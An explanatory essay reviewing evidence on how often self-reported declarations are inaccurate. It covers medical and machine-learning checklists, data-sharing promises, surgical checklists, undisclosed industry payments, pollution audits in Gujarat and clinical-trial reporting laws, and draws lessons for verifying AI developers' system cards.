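Developers describe their own work in system cards, much as researchers and hospital staff do when they complete a checklist, promise to share their data or declare payments from drug companies. Several studies have compared such statements with the finished paper, a video recording or another organisation's accounts.

### Checklists that authors send to medical journals

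Dozens of medical journals ask authors to submit a completed CONSORT checklist with a trial report, giving the page where each item appears. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, tested whether the reports contained the information. They picked 12 trials at random from three journals that publish the checklists and looked at six items that matter for judging bias, such as how the investigators assigned patients to treatments.

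Six of the 12 papers came with the wrong checklist. Trials that randomise whole clinics instead of individual patients, for example, need an extended version, which had existed for years. Of the other six papers, only one matched its checklist on all six items. In one of the remaining five, the authors had ticked the item on allocation concealment, the steps that stop investigators from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. In the paper, they wrote only that someone made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one blindly for each participant, which doesn't explain how the team kept the assignments hidden.

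Five mismatches in six papers are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The count includes some harmless cases, because Blanco and colleagues recorded a partial inconsistency when the information was in the paper but not in the part the authors had cited. But editors and reviewers had accepted all 12 papers, including the six with the wrong form. Blanco and colleagues suspect that a completed checklist can falsely reassure editors and reviewers.

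### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors a similar set of questions. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, checked 119 "yes" answers from 15 papers submitted in 2022 and found that 16 (13.4%) did not match the paper. One team answered that it had discussed possible negative effects on society, but its paper discussed only benefits. One person did the checking and accepted the authors' answer when unsure of the technical details. Some mismatches may come from later revisions of the papers.

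This check could show only whether the text contained what the authors said it did. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who invented their results could complete the form just as easily.

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, went further and ran the code. Authors at the STAI-X 2026 conference listed the script behind each table and figure and stated how much of the result others could reproduce. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 results from 36 papers, and human reviewers approved any complaint before it went to the authors. The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, 14 of them about missing code. One team had listed several scripts as available but left them out of its submission; it then supplied them and corrected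 its checklist.

Only that one team reported correcting its checklist, so the 20 issues can't be counted as 20 false statements. The agent may have missed problems, because it lacked the time or resources to reproduce 68 of the results in full. It was also inconsistent. When Dong and colleagues ran it three more times on the ten papers with issues, it flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results for the authors to act on.

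Authors' statements also influenced what the agent looked for. One paper's checklist gave instructions for assembling a table from saved results, and in all three runs the agent followed them without rerunning the experiments. When Dong and colleagues gave it a blank checklist instead, in one run it traced the numbers back to their source and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness in an AI tool that reviews NeurIPS checklists. The tool became significantly more lenient when AI rewrote the authors' justifications. An auditor who tests an agent only in the ways its developer suggests could be misled too.

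In a much larger study of such checklists, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They mainly tested whether the answers were consistent with one another, not whether they were true. For example, authors contradict themselves if they say they neither used nor created any datasets or other artefacts but also say they documented them. Of the 1,809 checklists in the main track, 281 (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction of this kind. The study's abstract gives 6% without explaining the difference.

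ACL Rolling Review warned authors in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that their answers would be public and that misleading ones could lead to rejection. Yet these papers all passed review with contradictions that a simple script could have found.

Jinnath and Zhao also judge 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers to be inadequate. This figure is less convincing because they counted any explanation of ten words or fewer as a failure. ACL Rolling Review gives "We were unable to find the license for the dataset we used" as an example of a proper justification. That has 12 words, and an author who made the same point in eight would have failed. The 213 explanations left completely blank, about a tenth of the total, are harder to defend.

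### Promises to share data

Many journals require authors to state whether other researchers can have the data behind a paper. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined every article that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had said they were willing to share their data, so the team asked for it. According to the results quoted in metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, 254 authors replied and 123 supplied the data, about 7% of those who had promised it.

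Most of the others didn't answer. Of the authors who replied, 48% kept their promise, so the 7% figure is low largely because so few replied. Some of those who didn't reply may have changed jobs or taken the request for spam, but a researcher who needs the data still doesn't get it, just as with a refusal.

In an earlier and much smaller test, *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) asked ten authors for data that the journals' rules required them to share. Three did not respond, two had email addresses that no longer worked, and one asked for more information. The other four refused, even when reminded of the rule.

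Authors seem to keep their promises more often when they pledge to make data public than when they pledge to send it on request. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites a study of 7,750 biomedical papers in which 9% pledged to make all their data public and 3% did so. About a third therefore kept the pledge, possibly because the authors had already prepared the files when they submitted the paper. However, *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) followed the links in 430 language-processing papers that promised data, code, models or tools, and found that many links to data and a smaller share of links to code led nowhere.

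### Ticked boxes in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. At each stage, the team is supposed to confirm aloud items such as the patient's identity and allergies. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the electronic records of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video of what the staff did.

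Staff completed an average of 89% of the items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. Even if staff had ticked every item they discussed, nearly half of the ticks would have been for items nobody mentioned at the right time. The records also showed the final stage as done in 42 of the 45 operations (93%), but the video showed it in only 36, so in at least six operations someone recorded a stage that had not taken place on time.

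The count from the video probably understates how many safety checks the staff made, because Møller and colleagues counted only items that someone spoke aloud. They would have missed a nurse silently reading the patient's allergies in the notes. Speaking aloud is part of the checklist's purpose, however, because it lets the rest of the team notice a mistake. The staff had also consented to the recording, so they may have been more careful than usual.

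Other studies have found gaps between having a checklist and using it. Hospitals in Colorado reported that surgical checklists were standard practice, but trained staff who observed the process 854 times in ten hospitals found incomplete use (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* (2022) found that 93% of patients' charts contained the form, but only 22% of the forms were complete. Readers could at least see from the blank boxes that something might be missing, whereas a false tick would have hidden the omission.

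### Conflicts of interest and payment records

Doctors who write research papers or treatment guidelines usually have to declare any money they receive from companies with an interest in the subject. In the United States, drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, looked up 149 doctors who had declared no financial interests when writing guidelines for the American Academy of Ophthalmology. The database listed payments to 81 of them (54.4%).

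*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* (2024) found a similar rate in research on pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. Of the 247 American doctors it covers, 182 had explicitly denied any conflict. Companies had paid 101 of those 182 (55%) more than $100 over about three years. Many of the amounts were small. Of the 121 doctors who received payments and did not declare a conflict, 54 had received $1,000 or less.

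Counting only larger payments gives a lower rate, but the rate also depends on the denominator. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (2026) examined 683 presenters at two surgical meetings and found that 82 (12%) had a significant conflict they had not disclosed. The paper counts the other 88% as having disclosed appropriately, but most of them had nothing significant to disclose. Of the 165 presenters who had a significant conflict, half did not disclose it. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* (2022) found a higher rate of disclosure in another field, where 77% of the 116 authors with relevant payments disclosed all of them.

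These studies took little work because someone else had already recorded the payments. A researcher can look up a doctor's name, add up the payments for the relevant years and compare the total with the declaration, without the doctor's help. Gabelica and colleagues, by contrast, had to contact 1,792 authors, and Møller and colleagues needed cameras and three people to assess the videos. Checking declarations was also harder before Open Payments. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) relied on a database that ProPublica journalists had compiled from the published figures of just seven companies.

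The company and the doctor also report separately, so a payment stays in the database even if the doctor forgets or hides it. That makes Open Payments more useful for this purpose than a second form from the same doctor would be. But companies can make mistakes, and the database does not cover everyone. The study of the surgical meetings had to exclude 57% of the 1,588 presenters.

A public database alone doesn't make declarations accurate, either. Open Payments had been online for about nine years when the first of those two meetings took place, and any organiser could have searched it beforehand.

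### Which statements go wrong most often

The mismatch rates below range from 13% to 93%, but they measure different things.

| Study | Statement | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | Authors will share data | 93% of 1,792 did not supply it |
| Blanco and colleagues | The paper contains the CONSORT items | 5 of 6 papers had at least one mismatch |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The doctor has no financial interests | 54% of 149 had recorded payments |
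| Møller and colleagues | Staff completed the surgical item | At least 47% of ticks had no match on video |
| Liu and Shah | The paper meets the NeurIPS item | 13% of 119 answers were wrong |

A whole checklist is more likely to contain an error than any single answer in it. The papers that Liu and Shah checked had about eight "yes" answers each. If each answer had a 13.4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 68% of such checklists would contain at least one error. A system card with dozens of claims could easily contain a false one even if each claim were very likely to be true.

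Promises about future conduct were the least reliable. Offering data on request is easy, but fulfilling the offer may mean finding old files and removing patients' names, usually for no reward. A developer's promise to report future incidents could fail for the same reason. The NeurIPS answers were the most reliable, probably because they were about a paper that the authors had just written and the reviewers had in front of them.

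These rates include few vague statements, because nobody can score them. NeurIPS asks whether the research conforms "in every respect" with its code of ethics, and a checker would struggle to prove a "yes" wrong. Liu and Shah left out two of the 18 questions on the 2022 form because they couldn't establish the right answers. The 13% therefore applies only to questions that a reader could settle.

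It is harder to say how much difference checking makes, because none of these studies randomly assigned which statements would be checked. Some errors clearly persist because nobody looks for them. A recent article on data sharing, quoted by Times Higher Education, calls monitoring at most journals "almost non-existent". The ACL, which runs major conferences on language processing, requires authors to verify every citation, but in its final checks for the 2026 conference it found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent works.

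### Explanations other than dishonesty

Some people misread the question. The CONSORT item on who was blinded (who did not know which treatment each patient received) begins with "If done". Blanco and colleagues think this wording may lead authors who report unblinded trials to think they can skip the item. Authors also used "random" loosely, writing for example that a nurse "randomly opened" an envelope. At NeurIPS in 2019, 3% of authors did not answer "yes" to an item that every paper should have satisfied, and *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) suggests they interpreted it differently.

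Conflict-of-interest forms can be confusing in the same way. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* (2022) dropped several categories on an orthopaedic society's form, including unpaid consulting and paid employment, because Open Payments has no equivalent for them. A doctor may also have thought that a $200 payment did not count.

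Delegation is another likely cause. In the Copenhagen operating theatre, one nurse ticked all 28 items, including those that were the anaesthetists' job. In 14 of the 45 records, most of the anaesthesia items were blank, while in the other 31 nearly every item was ticked. Some nurses may have ticked whatever they assumed their colleagues had done. Similarly, an employee who compiles a system card from several teams' results may sincerely report a test that another team changed or never finished.

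Circumstances can also change after someone signs a statement or completes a checklist. A researcher whose email address no longer works may have meant to share data before moving to another hospital, and authors may cut a paragraph from a paper during revision.

None of this fully explains the large undeclared payments, or why the four authors refused to share data even after being reminded of the rule. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* (2025) reports that 37 presenters who declared nothing had significant conflicts, with a median payment of about $30,000. Few of them had probably forgotten such sums, though some may have thought the money irrelevant to their talk.

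In the pelvic mesh study, 101 doctors denied a conflict despite recorded payments, while only five declared one with no payment on record. Deliberate concealment would produce this imbalance, but so would forgetfulness, because people forget payments they received far more often than they falsely remember ones they never received.

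## Experiments on how to improve reporting

A form could improve the work it describes even if people complete it inaccurately. An author who has to give a page number for every item on a checklist may notice that the manuscript lacks one and add it. Several research teams have tested this and other measures by randomly assigning some manuscripts to a new procedure and handling the rest as usual. With enough manuscripts, the two groups should be otherwise similar, so a clear difference between the finished papers is probably due to the procedure.

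### A compulsory checklist that nobody checked

ARRIVE is a guideline for reporting research on live animals, including how researchers housed the animals, why they used that many and how they assigned them to treatments. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested an ARRIVE checklist at the journal *PLOS ONE* in an experiment known as IICARus. The researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. For 845 manuscripts, the journal required authors to complete the checklist, with page numbers, before the manuscript could move forward. The other 844 went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

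The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper came from, scored each one on 38 parts of the guideline. No paper reported all 38. The median paper in the checklist group covered 39.5% of the relevant parts, compared with 36.8% in the other group. Only the description of the animals' living conditions, such as lighting, temperature and food, improved significantly. It appeared in 74.1% of papers in the checklist group and 52.1% of the others.

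Full compliance was too strict a test to detect a modest benefit. Only one of the 672 papers adequately described the animals' characteristics and health, so at most one could have passed. The checklist may have had a small effect, since papers in its group scored higher on 29 of the 38 parts, mostly by a few percentage points. For example, 7.5% of papers in the checklist group explained how the researchers chose the number of animals, compared with 3.5% of the others. This difference was not significant after Hair and colleagues corrected for 38 comparisons.

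The journal also did not strictly enforce the requirement. If authors ignored two requests for a checklist, it let the manuscript through, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had none. Excluding these papers barely changed the results.

Reporting of living conditions probably improved most because these details are easy to add. An author can quickly look up the room temperature and loses nothing by stating it. A reviewer could think less of a study if the author admitted that the people who measured the results knew which animals had received the treatment, and reporting on this kind of blinding hardly differed between the groups (19.2% and 18.8%). A compulsory checklist for system cards might similarly produce more detail about tools and memory but little about failed safety tests.

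Reminding peer reviewers did not help much either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials of an email that listed ten important but often neglected items and asked reviewers to check for each. The 243 published reports of medical trials adequately covered an average of 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they did not. For 178 published trial protocols, the averages were 46.1% and 45.6%. The confidence intervals make a gain of more than about eight percentage points unlikely in either case.

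*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016) describes a randomised trial at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Authors revising their manuscripts received a checklist tailored to their type of trial. The tailored checklist made no overall difference to how complete their reports were.

### Journals that asked for missing information

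Reporting improved more when someone read the text and asked for what was missing. In January 2008 the CONSORT group published a guideline for abstracts, which are all some doctors read of a paper. *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) compared abstracts in five leading journals. *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* enforced the guideline by emailing authors to ask for changes or by having assistant editors make them. The *BMJ* mentioned it in its instructions to authors but had no policy for enforcing it. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention it.

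This study was an interrupted time series, in which researchers fit a trend to the months before a change and look for a break from that trend afterwards. It was not randomised, because the journals chose their own policies. Hopewell and colleagues scored 955 abstracts from 2006 to 2009 on nine items that fewer than half of abstracts included in 2006, such as who was blinded and who funded the trial.

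At the two journals that enforced the guideline, the average had already risen from 1.52 to 2.56 items before the policy began. It then jumped by 1.50 items and reached 5.41 by the end of 2009, 53% above what the earlier trend predicted. The other three journals showed no significant change.

Only two journals enforced the guideline, so some other change at either of them in early 2008 could explain part of the jump. The assessors also knew which journal each abstract came from, because each journal has its own style. Still, editors at all five journals could read the guideline, and the sudden rise occurred only at the two that enforced it.

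Enforcement made the abstracts more complete but did not prevent outcome switching. In late 2015, Goldacre and colleagues still found undeclared departures from the plan in most trial reports at the same two journals. None of the nine abstract items required an editor to look at the plan.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested a more thorough check in a randomised trial at *BMJ Open*. The journal already required authors to submit a CONSORT checklist, but Blanco's earlier study had found that these forms were often inaccurate. Some editors worry that peer reviewers who have to check such forms will have less to say about the research itself, so the team gave the job to a PhD student who knew CONSORT well. For 12 of 24 manuscripts, the student checked eight items that matter for judging bias and wrote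 specific requests for whatever was missing. One request was to state who was blinded instead of just calling the trial "double-blind". The editor sent these requests to the authors along with the usual reviews.

Before review, manuscripts in both groups adequately reported between four and five of the eight items on average. After review, the average was 7.01 in the group with the extra check and 5.68 in the other. The difference, adjusted for starting scores, was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

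The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group, so these had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each of them eight minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is a success for the journal. Without these six manuscripts, the difference rises to 1.75 items. It disappears only under the least favourable assumptions, that all three rejected control manuscripts would have reached a perfect score and the three in the other group would not have improved at all. That is unlikely, because none of the nine revised control manuscripts reached a perfect score.

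A trial of 24 manuscripts at one journal is still weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere. Blanco and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a statistician reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines, and the effect was smaller than expected. Their own trial also measured only the eight items the student had checked, so it can't show whether the rest of each paper improved.

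The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, which is a lot for a journal with thousands of submissions but very little for a company about to launch an agent. Software might reduce the staff time needed, though none of these trials tested an automated checker. The AI tools that checked machine-learning papers and checklists were sometimes inconsistent or too lenient, so a trial of such a tool would need people to score the final papers.

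### Help while writing

Including an item in a first draft may be easier than adding it to a finished paper. *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) asked 41 master's and doctoral students to write up the methods of real medical trials in four hours, using the trials' protocols. Each student wrote six parts. For three, chosen at random, an online tool called COBWEB displayed the relevant CONSORT items, the key points to cover and an example of good reporting.

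The researchers had listed in advance which facts from each protocol a complete account should contain. On a ten-point scale, the students averaged 7.1 with the tool and 5.0 without it. The tool helped most with describing the trial's design, where students averaged 8.1 with it and 2.7 without it. It made no significant difference to the scores for blinding or outcomes.

The parts that students wrote with the tool scored higher than the same parts of the published papers, which averaged 5.4, although the assessors knew which texts had been published. But the students had no stake in the trials. They could describe a weakness without harming their own careers or a company's sales, so the experiment mainly measured whether the tool keeps writers from forgetting what to report.

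Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried a similar idea with researchers writing up their own studies. They gave 65 researchers a template with the items from a reporting guideline built in, and told another 65 which guideline to use. Only 37 of the 130 sent back a finished manuscript. Researchers with the template fully reported an average of 57% of the items, compared with 50% for the others. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 5 percentage points worse to 18 points better, so the trial doesn't show whether the template helped.

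Struthers and colleagues promised every participant a free expert check of their manuscript, but received fewer than a third of the manuscripts. A voluntary template for AI developers could also have a low return rate.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The journal experiments measured whether authors included information, not whether it was true. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested accuracy directly, in collaboration with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential for pollution must submit an audit every year. An outside auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the regulator.

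Factories normally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to report what the factory wants. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study. Auditors were probably often skipping measurements and making up the results.

The study covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes over two years:

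- **Random assignment.** They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
- **Central payment.** They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

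Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other factories, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' readings under both systems with independent measurements. The percentages below are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates.

| System | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
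| Usual | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| With the changes | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The changes removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some of the original gap may not have come from lying, because factories knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their filters just for that day. But factories in both groups knew their audit dates, so this can't easily explain why the gap shrank.

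The pattern of readings also suggests that auditors made up readings. For particulates, which are tiny particles in smoke, 73% of auditors' readings under the usual system were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. A made-up reading just under the limit would pass without looking suspiciously good. The changes reduced the share in this range to 39%, still well above the 14% in the repeat readings, so some false reporting continued.

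Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. They were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This suggests that a buyer reading an AI audit should ask who chose and paid the auditor, and not rely only on the auditor's reputation.

Factories with the new system also polluted less than the other group, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty factories in the other group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the fall was in water pollution and among the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly.

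This pattern probably arose because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for exceeding the limit by less than half, but it usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because without repeat checks an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment factories could keep hiring auditors known to be lenient. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. However, the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could explain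 the jump.

The study lasted only two years, and the staff who repeated the readings might eventually collude with auditors. The new system cost an estimated $1,300 per factory, including the cost of reducing pollution. The researchers estimate that the benefits were several times larger, but say these figures are far from definitive.

### Requiring a form, checking it and checking the facts

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a person approves large payments by Quillpay, the invented invoice agent. It could require the company to answer a question about human approval on a form. It could also have someone read the answer and ask what happens when the agent pays invoices in a batch. Or it could send the agent a batch that includes a €900 invoice and check whether that payment waits for a person's approval. Only this test would directly reveal that Quillpay skips the approval step.

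IICARus tested a required form. Hopewell et al. and Blanco et al. studied the effect of having someone read the text and request missing information. The student at *BMJ Open* could see that a paper did not say who was blinded, but if the authors replied that the assessors were, the student couldn't tell whether this was true. Such requests might even increase the number of false statements, because some authors may invent an answer rather than admit a flaw, but neither study measured this.

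Only the Gujarat experiment included a check of the facts, and it combined that check with new ways of choosing and paying auditors, so it can't show what repeat checks would achieve if companies kept hiring their own auditors. None of the journal trials tested whether papers improve when editors compare them with the registered plan, which would be the closest equivalent to checking an AI developer for selective reporting.

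The 80% reduction is also not a forecast for AI, because the Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants by a standard method and the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. The audits were compulsory, although about 30% of the factories did not submit one in a given year. An agent developer that publishes voluntarily can stop if checks become uncomfortable.

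## What journal rules, laws and regulators' letters changed

Drug companies and universities could once decide which tests to make public, much as AI developers can now. Over about twenty years, journals, legislators and regulators limited that freedom, and researchers counted how many trials appeared in the registries before and after. Nobody seems to have tested these measures in a randomised experiment, so other changes in the same years could explain part of any improvement.

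### The journals' rule of 2005

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group that includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered clinical trials. The rule took effect in 2005. Investigators had to register new trials before enrolling patients, and had until September 2005 to register trials already under way. A 1997 US law already required registration, but only for a small number of trials (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*).

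*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted registrations before and after the deadline. The registry held 13,153 trials in May and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. The rule almost certainly caused most of this rise, because a gradual trend towards openness would not produce such a large increase in five months. Some of the rise was a one-off, because investigators were registering trials they had started earlier.

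The editors had no legal powers, but they controlled publication in their journals, which most researchers badly want. The rule gave them no hold over a company that planned to hide a trial's results, because such a company lost nothing by being barred from a journal. Journals followed the rule voluntarily, and Zou and colleagues note that some journals still published unregistered trials. The rule also covered only the plan, so an investigator could register a trial and never report the results, or report different outcomes from the registered ones, as many did.

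### A law that required results

The US Congress went further in September 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA). It requires the sponsor, the organisation responsible for a trial, to register most trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, apart from the earliest safety trials. The sponsor must also post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of the last measurement for the main outcome. The maximum fine was originally $10,000 a day.

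Zou and colleagues examined 142 trials that companies had used to win FDA approval between 2005 and 2014 for 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs. The law covered 41 of these trials, and the other 101 had finished too early. Companies registered and posted results for all 41 covered trials. They registered 64% of the 101 earlier trials and posted results for only 10%.

This comparison probably makes the law look more powerful than it was. Sponsors of the earlier trials did not have to post results, and ClinicalTrials.gov had no section for results until 2008. Campaigners were also pressing companies to be more open during these years, and the journals' rule was already in force. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their study can show an association but not a cause.

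A smaller study has a better comparison group. In *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials*, Marin dos Santos and Atallah (2015) looked at registered trials of five best-selling antibody drugs and separated the later trials that the law covered from those it did not.

| Trials | Number | Results posted in the registry | Published in a journal |
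|---|---|---|---|
| Completed 2002–2006 | 44 | 13.6% | 63.6% |
| Completed 2008–2012, law did not apply | 87 | 35.6% | 70.1% |
| Completed 2008–2012, law applied | 57 | 70.2% | 84.2% |

Posting rose by 57 percentage points among trials that the law covered and by 22 points among those it did not. If the covered trials would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, the law accounts for about 35 points of their rise. The true effect could be larger, because a company that sets up a system to report covered trials may also use it for its other trials. It could also be smaller, because the law applies mainly to trials with a link to the United States, and their sponsors may have been more open anyway. The difference in journal publication between the two later groups was not statistically significant.

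### Why compliance was 100% in one study and 41% in another

Congress left it unclear which trials the law covered. The US health department clarified this in a regulation that took effect in 2017, and the first trials under the clarified rules were due to report in January 2018. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials that they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of these trials, and had done so on time for 40.9%.

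Timing partly explains the gap between these figures and Zou's 100%. Zou and colleagues counted results posted at any time up to March 2017, more than two years after the last drug in their sample was approved, so the fair comparison is with DeVito's 63.8%. They also used a standard of 30 days after approval, and even by then companies had posted results for only 78% of the 41 trials.

The rest of the gap is mainly due to who ran the trials. Every trial in Zou's sample had industry funding and supported a successful application to the FDA. Such a company has a regulatory department, expects to deal with the agency for years, and must certify that it has complied with the registry rules. In DeVito's sample, just over half of the trials had sponsors outside industry, and the median trial had 57 participants. After adjusting for other characteristics, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds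 of posting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and other non-government sponsors outside industry. The odds for sponsors with the most registered trials were about 12 times the odds for those with the fewest.

The US government's trials did worst, with 31.4% posted on time. This suggests many sponsors missed the deadline for reasons other than profit. Universities and agencies often had no office to track it. Similarly, a large AI developer could meet a reporting deadline that a ten-person company forgets.

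Large companies with approved drugs sometimes report results late too. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, results took longer than the one-year limit to appear, although a few very late results could have raised that average.

Part of the apparent improvement between earlier figures and DeVito's comes from a better list of trials rather than from the 2017 regulation. A 2015 study found that sponsors reported 13.4% of trials within a year and 38.3% at any time. But DeVito and colleagues point out that the 2015 researchers could not tell exactly which trials the law covered, so they included some that had no duty to report.

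The timing of sponsors' submissions is better evidence that the law changed behaviour. DeVito and colleagues found that submissions rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, especially from industry. General support for openness would not explain that timing. The deadline clearly influenced many sponsors, even though the FDA had taken no public action against anyone who missed it under the new regulation.

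### Public lists of overdue trials

The FDA did not publish compliance figures, so DeVito and colleagues built a website that does. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists trials by name, ranks the sponsors and shows how many days overdue each trial is. It also calculates the fines the US government could have imposed. Anyone can check an entry against ClinicalTrials.gov, and sponsors cannot easily blame errors on the tracker, because the law makes them responsible for keeping their registry entries accurate.

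Independent counts show that the share of due trials with no results has fallen since then. It was 36% in September 2019, more than 30% in 2021 (CenterWatch, *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says*) and 23% by January 2024 (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*). TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, from May 2026, gives an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%.

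This decline is weak evidence that public tracking works. The counts are cumulative, so the sponsor of a trial due in 2018 has had years to post its results late and remove it from the list of missing results. On-time posting is a better measure of whether sponsors changed their habits, and it barely improved at first. DeVito and colleagues found no improvement between July 2018 and September 2019, and CenterWatch cites estimates from 2021 that about 60% of trials still missed the deadline, about the same share as before.

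European regulators have had similar difficulties. The European Union requires sponsors of medicine trials to post results within 12 months. In 2018, researchers including Goldacre and DeVito found that sponsors had complied for 49.5% of trials. As in the United States, industry sponsors and those with many trials complied more often. A newer EU regulation allows fines, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that authorities rarely impose them. Among trials completed in France in 2021, 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector ones had results in a registry within three years.

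Publicity has at least made regulators respond. In May 2026 TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, publicised an academic study showing that half of medicine trials in Europe breached the new EU regulation. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency in June, and in July the agency announced measures to improve reporting (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). In France, the Paris public hospitals now plan to post all results from trials they funded by 2028, after a government report criticised the public sector's record. It is too early to tell whether these plans have raised posting rates.

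British universities faced more direct pressure. In 2018 and 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee investigated missing trial results, wrote to universities and hospital trusts, and warned that it could question those that failed to improve. The public tracker for European trials made it easy to see which universities were behind. Reporting by British universities rose afterwards, but it is hard to separate the committee's effect from that of the tracker and campaigners. The threat of a public hearing probably mattered more to universities than it would to a small company with no reputation to protect.

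### The mass email of March 2026

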